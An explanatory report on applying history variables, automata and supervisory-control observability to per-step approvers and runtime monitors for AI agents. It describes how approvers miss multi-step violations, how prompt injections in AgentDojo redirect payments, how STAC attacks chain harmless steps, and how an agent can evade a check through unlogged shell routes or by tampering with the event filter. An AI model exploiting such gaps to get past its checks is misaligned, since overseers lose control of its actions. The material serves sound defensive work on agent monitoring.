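# History variables and product automata: turning requirements on action sequences into per-step checks

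## Why judging each action alone is not enough

History variables and product automata are two devices from program verification, the branch of computer science that aims to prove that programs meet their specifications. Both deal with requirements on the order of events, for example, that a cash machine pays out only after someone has typed in a correct PIN. A history variable is an extra variable that records something about the past without changing anything else in the system. A product automaton pairs each state of the system with a state of a second, usually small machine that keeps a running summary of events. Either device turns a requirement on a whole sequence into a condition that a checker can test at a single moment.

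The idea is older than language models, but it now has a new use in supervising AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as open files, run commands, send messages and pay bills. A common safeguard is an approver, a person or program (often a second model) that allows or refuses each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file, and users approved 97% of those prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have started in a mode where a classifier model allows or refuses actions instead of the user.

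OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes many current controls as blocking disallowed actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. After some internal use of a long-running model, the company concluded that this was no longer enough. Steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to an outcome nobody would approve, so OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole session. According to *PASTABench* (2026), guard models (classifiers that screen what an agent does) typically treat each decision independently, and so have trouble with risks that build up from harmless-looking steps. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged runtime monitoring (checking an agent while it runs) the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

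### Events, histories and checks

An event is one recorded step of a run, such as a tool call, a tool result or a user's approval. The history at any moment is the finite sequence of events so far. A sequence property is a requirement that each whole run, taken as a sequence of events, either meets or breaks. For example, "every payment follows a login" is a sequence property, but "agents finish within an hour on average" isn't, because no single run can meet or break it.

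A per-step check allows or refuses the agent's next action before the agent executes it. The check can take into account what happened earlier in the run. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), appends the proposed tool call to the record of the run so far and tests whether the extended record complies with the specification, so a call that requires a prior login fails if the record contains no login. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reads part of the history, namely the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tool results and the agent's own prose from it.

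A memoryless check is a per-step check that uses only the proposed action and keeps nothing from earlier steps. A rule that blocks any payment above a fixed sum is memoryless, and it is enough to limit single payments. Memoryless checks are not enough when the same action is allowed after one history but forbidden after another.

### The running example

The example used from here on has four events:

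- *r*: the agent reads a confidential file
- *s*: the agent sends an external message
- *a*: the user approves release
- *o*: anything else

Once the agent has read anything, it may send only if an approval has come since the latest read. This requirement adapts the policy of no sending after a file read, which Schneider used in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) to illustrate enforcement by monitoring. His version has no approval event, so a single read rules out sending for the rest of the run. Adding approval brings the example closer to how people use agents and makes the order of events matter more, as a few histories show.

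| History | Verdict on the final send | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *o s* | allow | the agent has read nothing confidential |
| *r s* | refuse | no approval since the read |
| *r a s* | allow | the approval came after the read |
| *a r s* | refuse | the approval came too early |
| *r a r s* | refuse | the second read needs a new approval |
| *r a s s* | allow | one approval lasts until the next read |

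### Why no memoryless check works

A memoryless check amounts to a fixed table with one verdict for each kind of action, so it gives every send (*s*) the same verdict. But the requirement is to allow the send in the history *o s* and refuse it in *r s*. The check must either allow every send, which is wrong for *r s*, or refuse every send, which is wrong for *o s*. So no memoryless check gives the right verdict on every history.

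The argument applies however capable the approver is. A better model or a more careful person who sees only "the agent wants to send a message" must still give the same answer for both histories. Randomizing the answer doesn't help either. If the check allows sends with probability *p*, it wrongly refuses the send in *o s* with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly allows the send in *r s* with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

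A memoryless check can still prevent every violation by refusing all sends, or by refusing all reads so that no send ever follows one. But either approach also forbids actions that the requirement permits. The proof rules out only a memoryless check that prevents every violation and allows everything else.

A real approver has access to the recipient and text of a message as well as the letter *s*, so it may well catch a message that quotes the confidential file word for word. But the requirement concerns what the agent read and when the user approved, and a message such as "the figures look fine, go ahead" doesn't reliably show either. The proof still applies if two histories end in actions that look the same to the approver but need opposite verdicts.

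### What the missing memory costs

Suppose 100 runs each end in a send, and 10 of those sends follow a confidential read that was not approved. The other 90 are legitimate because either the agent read nothing confidential or an approval came after the latest read. The check has to determine which of the 100 final sends are legitimate.

| Check | Legitimate sends blocked | Violations let through | Right verdicts |
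|---|---|---|---|
| refuse every send | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| allow every send | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| toss a fair coin (on average) | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| remember one bit | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If a check allows each send with probability *p*, the expected number of wrong verdicts is 90(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 90 − 80*p*. The minimum is 10, reached when the check approves every send. Anyone who chose a check by accuracy alone would therefore pick one that offers no protection. If only one send in a thousand were a violation, that same check would be 99.9% accurate.

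The last row of the table needs one bit of memory, a flag that starts down. Reading a confidential file raises the flag, an approval lowers it, and sends and other events leave it unchanged. The check allows a send exactly when the flag is down. This works because the flag is up if and only if the agent has read a confidential file and no approval has come since the latest read. Both sides of this equivalence are false at the start. A read makes both true, an approval makes both false, and other events change neither. The check is therefore correct for all 100 sends and for every other history.

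The flag is a small finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads events one at a time and chooses its next state from only its current state and the event. Schneider drew his own policy as an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", and ran it in step with the program. The automaton reads each step before the program takes it, and the program proceeds only if the automaton has a transition for that step. The check still decides one action at a time, before the action happens, and differs from the failed check only in the state it keeps between decisions.

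### When the state already records the read

In program verification, an invariant is a requirement that can be checked without looking at past states. A state is a snapshot of what a system currently stores, and an invariant is a condition on a single state that must hold in every state the system can reach. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, give mutual exclusion as an example: two processes must never both be in their critical sections, the stretches of code that only one of them may execute at a time. One snapshot is enough to check this condition. Invariants are simple to verify. For a finite system, a search program visits each reachable state once and tests the condition there.

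Baier and Katoen write that the PIN rule for cash machines is "not an invariant, since it is not a state property". A snapshot of a machine paying out money does not show whether a PIN came first. But whether the rule is a state property depends on what the state includes. If the machine has a field that records whether the current customer has entered a correct PIN, the rule becomes a condition on a single state. The machine must never pay out while that field reads "no".

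The same is true of the running example. If the agent's mail program stores a mark when confidential material is open and unapproved, the requirement is already an ordinary invariant, namely that the mark is never set in a reachable state where the agent has just sent a message. A check that can read the mark needs no memory of its own. If the system stores no such mark, someone has to add one, and the flag from the previous section serves this purpose.

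One bit is enough here because the requirement depends on only one distinction among all possible pasts. Other requirements depend on more, such as Baier and Katoen's example of a drinks machine that must never have dispensed more drinks than it has taken coins. A checker for that rule must track how many more coins the machine has taken than drinks it has dispensed, and no finite automaton can do this because the number has no upper limit. A checker that keeps the complete history can turn any safety property (roughly, a requirement whose every violation becomes irreversible at some definite point in the run) into an invariant, but a finite automaton suffices only if finitely many distinctions about the past matter.

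### The same gap in real agent data

Real agents produce the pairs of histories that the proof relies on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes two banking runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. In both runs the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the transaction records, while in the other it goes to an account that appears only in a planted email. An approver who looks only at the transfer cannot tell where the account number came from.

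Kekatos and colleagues then measured how much history helps by replaying recorded runs through a monitor. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful attacks on the banking tasks but also fired on 44.0% of the benign runs. When the rule flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data, false alarms fell to 24.0% and detection fell to 70.0%. Detection could not rise, because the second rule flags a subset of what the first one flags. The false alarm rates come from only 25 benign runs, but across 700 benign banking runs by many models, adding history changed 75 verdicts, and every change removed a false alarm. These results are much less clean than those for the 100 imaginary runs. Whether a payee has appeared before is only a proxy for whether the user wanted the payment, so a monitor with a perfect record of past payees still makes mistakes.

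*MobileGrail* (2026) comes closer to a direct test of the proof. It studies guard models for agents that operate phones, using 35 pairs of steps in which the agent performs the same action, once as the decisive step of an unsafe run and once with the user's authorisation. A guard passes a pair only if it blocks the first step and allows the second. The guard passed 22 pairs with its full remembered state and 7 without the part that holds the context of the task. A check that saw only the action would have passed none, so the reduced guard probably passed those 7 partly because it still kept a record of progress.

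Memory also doesn't help with events that the checker never receives. Kekatos and colleagues wrote several general rules that forbid a risky action without an earlier approval, much like the requirement on *r*, *s* and *a*. On AgentDojo, these rules behaved exactly like memoryless ones because none of its 6,899 recorded runs contains an explicit approval.

### The claim to be tested

All this suggests that per-step approval is weak because of what the approver observes and remembers, not because it decides one step at a time. If that is right, a developer who worries about dangerous sequences can keep the approval step and improve what the approver observes and remembers. If it is wrong, some dangerous sequences will get past an approver however much of the past it has, and the developer needs another kind of safeguard. *BraveGuard* (2026) gives one reason for doubt. It includes later network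 behaviour among the things an action's safety may depend on, and no approver can observe what has not happened yet.

Approvers can also miss dangerous actions for reasons unrelated to memory. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The danger was visible in the prompt itself, so a better record of the past would have helped them little. Missing history can therefore explain only the errors that remain once the approver is paying attention.

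## Deciding whether a requirement can be checked as the run proceeds

Giving an approver a memory helps only if a violation becomes definite at some moment in the run. In the running example, an unapproved send is a violation as soon as the agent makes it. By contrast, a violation of "every refund is eventually confirmed" never becomes definite during the run, because a confirmation may still come however many steps have passed without one. The first step in building a checker is therefore to find out which kind of requirement it has to check.

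### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties from liveness properties in 1977. Informally, a safety property says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both exactly. It treats every run as infinite, so if a run terminates, its final state is repeated forever. A finite sequence of events can likewise be extended with an endless series of "nothing happens" events.

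Let *P* be the set of runs that meet a requirement. For a run σ, write σ[..*i*] for the history made up of its first *i* events, and let β stand for any infinite continuation. *P* is a safety property if the following holds for every run σ:

> If σ ∉ *P*, then there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]β ∉ *P* for every β.

In words, if a run breaks the requirement, then after finitely many events no continuation can satisfy it. The history σ[..*i*] up to that point is a bad prefix.

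In the running example, *r s* is a bad prefix. So is *r s a*, because a later approval doesn't undo the send. But *r* alone isn't, since the user may still approve or the agent may never send anything. Every run that breaks the rule contains a first unapproved send, and the history up to and including that send is a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

By definition, a safety property cannot require something to happen at some unspecified time. It can only forbid things, and any violation must occur at an identifiable point. Many rules for agents have this form. *PrefixGuard* (2026) includes hand-written safety properties for agents on two benchmarks. Each property has a monitor that enters a permanent "bad" state exactly on the bad prefixes. The monitors have two to four states.

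### Liveness, and requirements that mix the two

*P* is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, meaning that every finite history α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

We can see that the refund rule is one by writing *f* for a refund, *c* for a confirmation and *o* for anything else, and letting one confirmation cover all refunds before it. After *f*, or after *f* and a thousand *o*'s, the run can still meet the rule by continuing with *c* and no further refunds.

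Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "the agent sends nothing until the user approves, and the user eventually approves", which is the conjunction of a safety property (no send before the first approval) and a liveness property (an approval eventually comes). Nothing later in a run can repair a send before the approval, so the whole requirement isn't a liveness property. It isn't a safety property either, because a run in which the agent sends nothing and the user never approves violates it without having a bad prefix.

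Alpern and Schneider proved that every sequence property splits in this way. Their proof uses topology, but there is also a short direct proof. Given any *P*, let *S* be the set of runs that contain no bad prefix of *P*, and let *L* be the set of runs that belong to *P* or contain a bad prefix of *P*.

- A run in both *S* and *L* has no bad prefix, so it must belong to *P*. Conversely, a run in *P* has no bad prefix and so belongs to both. Hence *P* is exactly the overlap of *S* and *L*.
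- *S* is a safety property, because a run outside *S* contains a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is outside *S* too.
- *L* is a liveness property. If a history isn't a bad prefix, some continuation puts it in *P* and therefore in *L*. If it is a bad prefix, every continuation is in *L*.

The safety part *S* captures everything in the requirement that a finite history can refute. For a pure liveness property, *S* is the set of all runs, so a checker for *S* never rejects a run.

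### A test on automata

If someone has already written the requirement as an automaton, they don't need to search for bad prefixes by hand. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, gave a mechanical test. It uses Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite sequences. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it can read the whole run while passing through accepting states infinitely often. The test has three steps:

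1. Delete every state from which the automaton can no longer accept.
2. Make every remaining state accepting.
3. Compare the runs that the automaton accepts before and after these changes.

If the two sets of runs are the same, the requirement is a safety property. If the altered automaton accepts every run, the requirement is a liveness property. Otherwise, the requirement is a mixture of the two, and the altered automaton accepts exactly the runs that meet its safety part.

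The test works because an automaton whose states are all accepting rejects a run only when it reaches an event for which it has no transition. This always happens after a finite history, and no continuation can then make the run acceptable. The altered automaton therefore always describes a safety property, and the original describes one only if both automata accept the same runs.

An automaton for the rule about confidential reads has the states "flag down", "flag up" and "violated". The first two are accepting. An unapproved send leads from "flag up" to "violated", where the automaton stays forever. Step 1 deletes "violated", so "flag up" now has no transition for *s*. Step 2 changes nothing, because the two remaining states are already accepting. The automaton still rejects exactly the runs with an unapproved send, so the rule is a safety property.

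The automaton for the refund rule needs only two states, "settled", which is accepting, and "open", which isn't. A refund leads to "open", a confirmation leads to "settled", and other events don't change the state. Step 1 deletes nothing, because a confirmation always leads from "open" back to "settled". Step 2 makes "open" accepting. The altered automaton accepts every run, including a refund followed by *o* forever, which the original rejected. So the rule is a liveness property and not a safety property.

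The test requires a finite automaton, but some safety properties can't be expressed that way. The drinks machine rule needs an unbounded count, yet it is a safety property because the first excess drink violates it, whatever happens later. The classification also affects proofs, since an invariance argument is enough to prove an automaton-based safety property, while a liveness property also needs an argument about progress.

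### What watching and stopping can enforce

Schneider asked which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that only watches the steps of a run and stops the run when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way, and so does an approver who allows or refuses each action. Schneider concluded that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties.

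His argument starts from the information available to the mechanism. The mechanism observes only one run, so the policy must be something that each run meets or breaks regardless of other runs. The mechanism also has no information about future steps. If a history would be unacceptable were the run to end there, the mechanism can't let it through just because some continuation would put it right, since the run might end there. Every history it lets through must therefore be acceptable as it stands. Finally, if the mechanism rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions mean that every violation is complete after some finite history and that nothing later can repair it, which is the definition of a safety property.

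Under this argument, the mechanism would have to refuse every refund, because a run that ends right after a refund breaks the rule. This prevents unconfirmed refunds, since enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but it also blocks the refunds that the agent would have confirmed. Schneider's example is a seller who must serve customers who have paid. After a payment, an automaton can block every action except serving the customer, but it can't make the seller act.

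*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies a similar analysis to tool-using agents. It considers a gate that cannot undo an executed action and must not interfere with a run that complies with the policy. Such a gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's class of automaton can recognise the histories that have not yet violated the policy. Letting the gate replace a forbidden action with another does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

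Per-step approval is therefore limited by more than what the approver observes and remembers. An approver with a perfect record of the past still can't make a confirmation happen. Information about the future would help, and some systems provide it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes an agent for a security operations centre that needs the incident response team's approval before it isolates a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, a run-time check detects the omission only when the agent tries to isolate the computer, after it has made all the earlier model calls. *CaMeLoT* instead checks the plan before the agent starts, which also allows it to test liveness properties. However, this check covers only the parts of the run that the plan fixes in advance.

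### Making the refund rule checkable

Without a plan to inspect, the developer has to replace the refund rule with a safety property that comes close to it.

One way is to set a deadline by requiring that one of the five actions after a refund be a confirmation. A refund followed by five actions with no confirmation among them is then a bad prefix. The monitor needs seven states: "settled", one for each number of remaining actions from five down to one, and "violated". If the agent makes another refund before the first is confirmed, the countdown for the first continues. When one action remains, the check blocks every action except a confirmation. If the confirmation has to come from someone else, such as a bank, the check can only make the agent wait until it arrives.

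The deadline has to count actions, not seconds. Schneider points out that a limit on waiting time is a safety property, but a mechanism that stops programs can't enforce it because it can't stop the clock. (Enforcement also assumes, among other things, enough memory and a checker that the agent can't tamper with.) A monitor can still detect a missed deadline. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control Operational Procedures* (2026), a readback must follow an instruction within 30 time units. The monitor reports "not-yet-violated" until that time has passed, so it reports a violation only when it is too late to prevent it.

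The other way is to check at the end of the session. The developer treats "end the session" as an event and forbids it while a refund is open. The bad prefixes are the histories in which the session ends with a refund still open, and the check can prevent them by blocking that event until the agent has confirmed the refund. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces rules on the skills that agents load, lists a similar safety property, in which the agent must meet an obligation before it releases an artifact. In both cases the rule attaches the obligation to a later action that the check can block.

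Four runs show what each version gives up.

| Run | Eventually confirmed | Confirmed within five actions | Confirmed by session end |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund, one other action, confirmation, end | met | met | met |
| refund, five other actions, confirmation, end | met | broken | met |
| refund, one other action, end | broken | met | broken |
| refund, then other actions forever | broken | broken | met |

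The deadline rules out late confirmations that would have satisfied the original requirement. It also lets the agent stop early and leave a refund open. The check at the end of the session catches open refunds when the session closes normally, but it doesn't limit how long a customer waits, and an agent that never closes the session never violates it. It also can't prevent a crash from ending the session with a refund open. A developer who imposes both rules gets the right verdict on three of the four runs but wrongly rejects the one with the late confirmation.

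### Verdicts while the run is still going

A monitor can also keep the original refund rule and report its status without enforcing it. A monitor with only the verdicts "true", "false" and "inconclusive" is useless here, because it would return "inconclusive" forever. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split "inconclusive" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". For a rule that every request eventually gets an answer, the verdict is "possibly false" while a request is open and "possibly true" otherwise.

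De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, defined the four verdicts for runs that eventually end, such as business processes. In the terms that *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) uses, they are:

| Verdict | If the run ended now | If the run continues |
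|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | requirement met | no continuation breaks it |
| currently satisfied | requirement met | some continuation breaks it |
| currently violated | requirement broken | some continuation repairs it |
| permanently violated | requirement broken | no continuation repairs it |

The refund rule alternates between "currently violated" and "currently satisfied" throughout the session. The rule about confidential reads is "currently satisfied" until the first unapproved send and "permanently violated" from then on. The rule that the agent must log in at some point starts as "currently violated" and becomes "permanently satisfied" at the first login, after which the monitor can stop.

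The verdict at the end of a run is final, so the monitor needs a signal that the run has ended. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) warns against treating an observed history as a completed run. For example, a refund that is still open in the middle of a session is a reason to remind the agent, but it is not yet a failure.

De Giacomo and colleagues built an automaton for each of the four verdicts and proved that the four differ only in which states are accepting. The requirement's own automaton is therefore enough, once each state is labeled by whether it is accepting and whether the run can still reach a state of the opposite kind from it. In the refund automaton, "settled" is labeled "currently satisfied" and "open" is labeled "currently violated". An approver that enforces a rule must refuse any action that leads to a "permanently violated" state.

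### Six agent requirements

Rules that developers write for agents are often safety properties. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives four, including "refund only after a policy check" and "at most two transfers". For each rule, the paper constructs a run that breaks the rule, although each of its calls would be legitimate in some compliant run. The paper's monitor, ContrAgent, caught all four violations, while a guard that looks at single calls caught none, which the way the runs were constructed guarantees.

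A rule's formula can differ from its wording even when the rule is classified correctly. Another of the four rules requires the user to reconfirm before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. The formula in the paper forbids every send before the first reconfirmation and doesn't mention the read. Taken on its own, it would forbid a send by an agent that has read nothing, and it would allow a send after a new untrusted read if the user had reconfirmed earlier. Both the worded rule and the formula are safety properties, so the automaton test can't detect the difference.

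Some requirements aren't sequence properties. For example, one requirement might be that the agent's messages must not depend on the contents of a confidential file. A single run can't reveal a violation, because the agent might have sent the same messages whatever the file contained. Checking this requires comparing runs with different file contents. Schneider notes that mechanisms claiming to prevent such leaks instead enforce a stricter rule on single runs, such as forbidding the agent from sending messages after it reads the file.

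| Requirement | Kind | What completes a violation | What a per-step check can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund before a policy check | safety | a refund with no earlier check | refuse the refund |
| At most two transfers | safety | the third transfer | refuse the transfer |
| Answer each customer within 30 seconds | safety | 30 seconds without an answer | report the failure, but not prevent it |
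| Every refund is eventually confirmed | liveness | no finite history | enforce a deadline in actions or a check at session end |
| No send until the user approves, and the user eventually approves | safety and liveness combined | a send before the approval; endless waiting never completes one | refuse early sends, but not make the user approve |
| Messages do not depend on the confidential file | compares several runs | nothing within one run | enforce a stricter rule, such as no sends after a read |

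## Choosing what the checker observes

A checker can enforce a safety property only if it receives the events that the property depends on. One bit of memory is enough for the rule about confidential reads, but the bit is useless if the checker receives no signal when a read happens. A developer therefore has to choose which events the checker receives, and in how much detail, before working out what it should store.

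### The condition for an exact check

The observation map π takes a history *h* to π(*h*), everything the checker has received by the end of *h*. The map can drop events, for example when a log omits file reads. It can also merge different events, for example when a log records that the agent read a file but not whether the file was confidential.

*AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. In one, the agent searches the code and reads files before it answers. In the other, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. A checker that receives only final answers gets the same input from both runs, so it can't enforce a rule that the agent must consult the code first.

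An exact check blocks every violation and nothing else. It requires the following condition to hold for all histories *h* and *h′* that have not yet broken the rule, and for every action *x* that the agent could propose after both:

> If π(*h*) = π(*h′*), then the right verdict on *x* is the same after *h* as after *h′*.

Suppose the condition fails for some *h*, *h′* and *x*. The checker has received the same information in both histories. Its memory and earlier verdicts depend only on that information, so they are the same too. It must therefore give *x* the same verdict after both histories, and one of those verdicts is wrong.

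Now suppose the condition holds. When the agent proposes *x*, the checker can pick any history that fits what it has received and allows *x* to come next, and compute the right verdict for that history. The real history also fits, so by the condition it has the same verdict. The condition therefore determines whether an exact check exists, but not whether a finite automaton can carry it out, because this procedure may need unlimited memory.

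### A log without file reads

In the running example, suppose the agent can read confidential files with a shell command that the log doesn't record. The observation map then deletes every *r*. If a history *h* ends with the flag down, as *o o o* and *r a* do, adding a read gives *h r*, which looks the same to the checker. But the rule allows a send after *h* and forbids it after *h r*, so the condition fails.

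No amount of memory can fix this. A transcript of every other event since the start of the run would be the same for *h* and *h r*. The memoryless check from the start of the report had the opposite problem. The system could have recorded the read for it, but the check stored no past events.

A checker might still guess from indirect clues. If agents usually read a confidential file before they write to a client, the checker could take a message to a client as evidence that the agent has read the file. Such guesses can reduce the average number of errors, but no guess is right for both *h* and *h r*.

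How much a gap in the log matters depends on which events are missing. The last column of the table below gives the most permissive check that still prevents every violation, assuming the check can't refuse a read it doesn't observe.

| Missing from the log | Histories that look the same | Right verdict on a send | Best safe check |
|---|---|---|---|
| other events and past sends | *r* and *o r* | refuse after both | the one-bit flag, with no loss |
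| whether a file was confidential | an ordinary read and *r* | allow, refuse | treat every read as confidential |
| approvals | *r a* and *r* | allow, refuse | refuse every send after a read |
| reads | no events and *r* | allow, refuse | refuse every send |

If the checker can't observe approvals, the best safe check is Schneider's original policy. A checker that can't observe reads can never rule out that the agent has just read something, so it has to refuse every send, even one that directly follows an approval.

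The first row shows that a checker doesn't need a complete record. Schneider's general rule is that a developer can leave out any event that would not change the monitor's state. In the running example, this covers everything except reads and approvals, though each proposed send must still reach the check. Schneider also warns that the filter that removes these events becomes part of the enforcement mechanism. A program that can tamper with the filter can get around the check.

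### Observability in supervisory control theory

Control engineers studied the same condition in the 1980s. A discrete-event system is one that changes through separate events, such as a machine starting, finishing a part or breaking down. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them. For example, it can stop a machine from starting but not from breaking down. Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, worked out when a suitable supervisor exists if it can observe only some events and disable only some.

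Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), state the result in a form that is easy to compare with the condition above. Let *K* be the set of histories that the designer wants to allow, out of those the system can produce. The map *P* replaces each event with what the supervisor observes, which may be nothing. *K* is observable if, whenever *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s′*) for two histories *s* and *s′* in *K*, every event possible after both either keeps both in *K* or takes both out. *K* is controllable if no event outside the supervisor's control can take a history out of *K*. A supervisor that allows exactly *K* exists if and only if *K* is observable and controllable.

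The running example is controllable, because only a send can complete a violation and the check can refuse sends. Whether an exact check exists therefore depends only on observability. *K* is observable if and only if the log contains both reads and approvals.

A program can test observability when both the system and the rule are finite automata. It follows two histories that look the same to the checker and searches for an event that the rule allows after one but forbids after the other. According to Schmidt's *ECE641 L6 handout*, the work is proportional to the number of system states times the square of the number of states in the rule's automaton. A developer can therefore test whether a proposed log is good enough before building the checker.

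If the test fails, the developer needs a stricter rule that the checker can enforce, but there may be no single best one. Suppose the log omits reads but the checker can block them. At the start of a run, it can permit reads and refuse sends, or permit sends and refuse reads. Permitting both is unsafe. Either choice is safe, but each permits actions that the other refuses.

Ramadge and Wonham consider only rules for which the observed events alone show whether a history complies, which they call normal rules. The original rule always contains a largest normal rule, which gives the strict checks in the last three rows of the table. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, found a weaker condition that also guarantees a largest solution and generally lets the system do more.

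A stricter rule can block many safe actions. Ramadge and Wonham describe a one-way track of four sections between two stations. Two vehicles use the track and must never be in the same section, but the supervisor doesn't observe when a vehicle passes from the first section into the second. The supervisor they compute holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the fourth section, even though the first section is empty well before then.

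### Covering every route

For an AI agent, the developer decides what counts as a "read" or a "send". Schneider warns that his two-state automaton enforces the rule about file reads only if every way of reading a file produces a read event and every way of sending a message produces a send event. The definitions have to include both the obvious routes and those deep inside the system.

An agent can often get the same result in many ways. It can read a file with a dedicated tool, print it with a shell command, find an excerpt in search results or receive its contents from another agent. It can send information by emailing it, posting a comment, uploading a file or requesting a web address that contains the information. A log of the email tool alone misses the other ways of sending information.

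Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply supervisory control to the software that executes an agent's tool calls. They list the assumptions under which a guarantee about their model also holds for the real system, and describe how the guarantee fails without each one. In one failure, the agent calls a deployment service directly from a shell, so the call never reaches the check. Running the agent in a sandbox prevents this as long as only a trusted program outside the sandbox holds the passwords and keys the tools need.

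A sandbox doesn't help with events that start outside the agent. Gu and Zhu give the example of an incident that should freeze all software releases. If nobody reports the incident to the checker, the checker goes on allowing releases. They distinguish three sources of such events:

- **Tool results** come back through the software that made the call, so the checker receives them automatically.
- **Human decisions** can go through the checker too, if an approval takes effect only when the user gives it there.
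- **Everything else**, such as an incident, needs its own reporting channel, and the report must arrive before the checker allows the next action.

The last requirement follows from the observation condition. If a report of a confidential read arrives one action late, the agent can send a message while the history still looks like one without a read. The checker can avoid this delay by requesting the information rather than waiting for a report. For example, Gu and Zhu suggest that it query the source of a release freeze before allowing a release.

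### Recording which file, which recipient and which approval

An event also needs enough detail. *Soteria* (2026) includes a rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking up the same reservation. If the log contains only tool names, looking up reservation 12 and looking up reservation 47 produce the same record. The rule allows the agent to cancel reservation 47 only if it has looked up reservation 47, which the log doesn't show, so the observation condition fails.

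Approvals raise the same problem. In the running example, *a* stands for "the user approves release", which doesn't specify what the user approved. Suppose the agent has read a price list and a personnel file, and the user agrees to release one of them to a client. A log that records only "approved" can't show whether the agent may send the personnel file. The log has to record the file for each read event, and both the file and the recipient for each send event and approval.

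Gu and Zhu attach each approval to a digest, a short code computed from the exact contents of what the user approved. Before the action, the checker computes the digest of the item the agent is about to use and compares the two, so an approval of one version of a program can't authorise a different version.

Some rules depend on facts that never appear in tool calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* checks recorded runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, against 37 policy rules that a monitor can decide from tool names, arguments and call order. It leaves out the rules that depend on the contents of the customer database. To include them, a developer would have to give the monitor access to the database or add the relevant facts to the log.

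The checker also needs raw text converted into events, and this conversion can go wrong. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to turn tasks and tool outputs into labelled events, which a deterministic program then checks against formal rules. If the model mislabels an event, the program correctly applies the rules to a false history. Simple pattern matching can fail too. One version of Kekatos and colleagues' converter identified acknowledgements by the letters "ack", so it treated every call to a tool with "slack" in its name as an approval. There were 595 such calls, and each stopped the rules from reporting violations for the rest of its run. Fixing this raised detection of successful attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

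How much detail to record depends on the purpose of the log. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that a record of whole runs is enough for a rough audit, but enforcing safety rules requires a record of individual tool calls and their parameters. It also found that descriptions of the recording systems it covered don't mention protection against tampering, so anyone who relies on such a log has to trust whoever holds it not to alter it.

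### Temporal rules on recorded agent runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well existing records support checking rules about the past. They used only runs that benchmark developers had already published, converted each to a sequence of events, and checked it with MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules. Each of their five general rules forbids one type of risky action unless an approval came earlier: destroying data, switching off protections, committing money, sending information out, and operating or reconfiguring devices.

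The first set of records, from AgentDojo, contains 6,899 runs by a May 2024 version of GPT-4o without any defence. The researchers excluded 96 runs because they had no usable tool calls, which left 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 benign runs. The attack succeeded in 1,931 runs. The second set, STAC, contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful final one.

| Records | Runs in which a rule fired | Rate |
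|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, at the harmful final step | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

STAC has no benign runs, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. A formally verified version of MonPoly and a separately developed monitor also found 347 violations in STAC, so a bug in the monitor probably didn't cause the errors. In 1,012 of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 342 it fired only at that call.

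These rates are weak evidence about the value of memory. Because no AgentDojo run contains an approval, each rule fires on every risky action, and a list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts. Both the rules and the list would also flag payments and messages in legitimate tasks. On the banking tasks, the five rules together caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 19 of 24 benign runs. On the travel tasks, where payments and messages are rare, they caught 16.5% of successful attacks and fired on 11.1% of benign runs.

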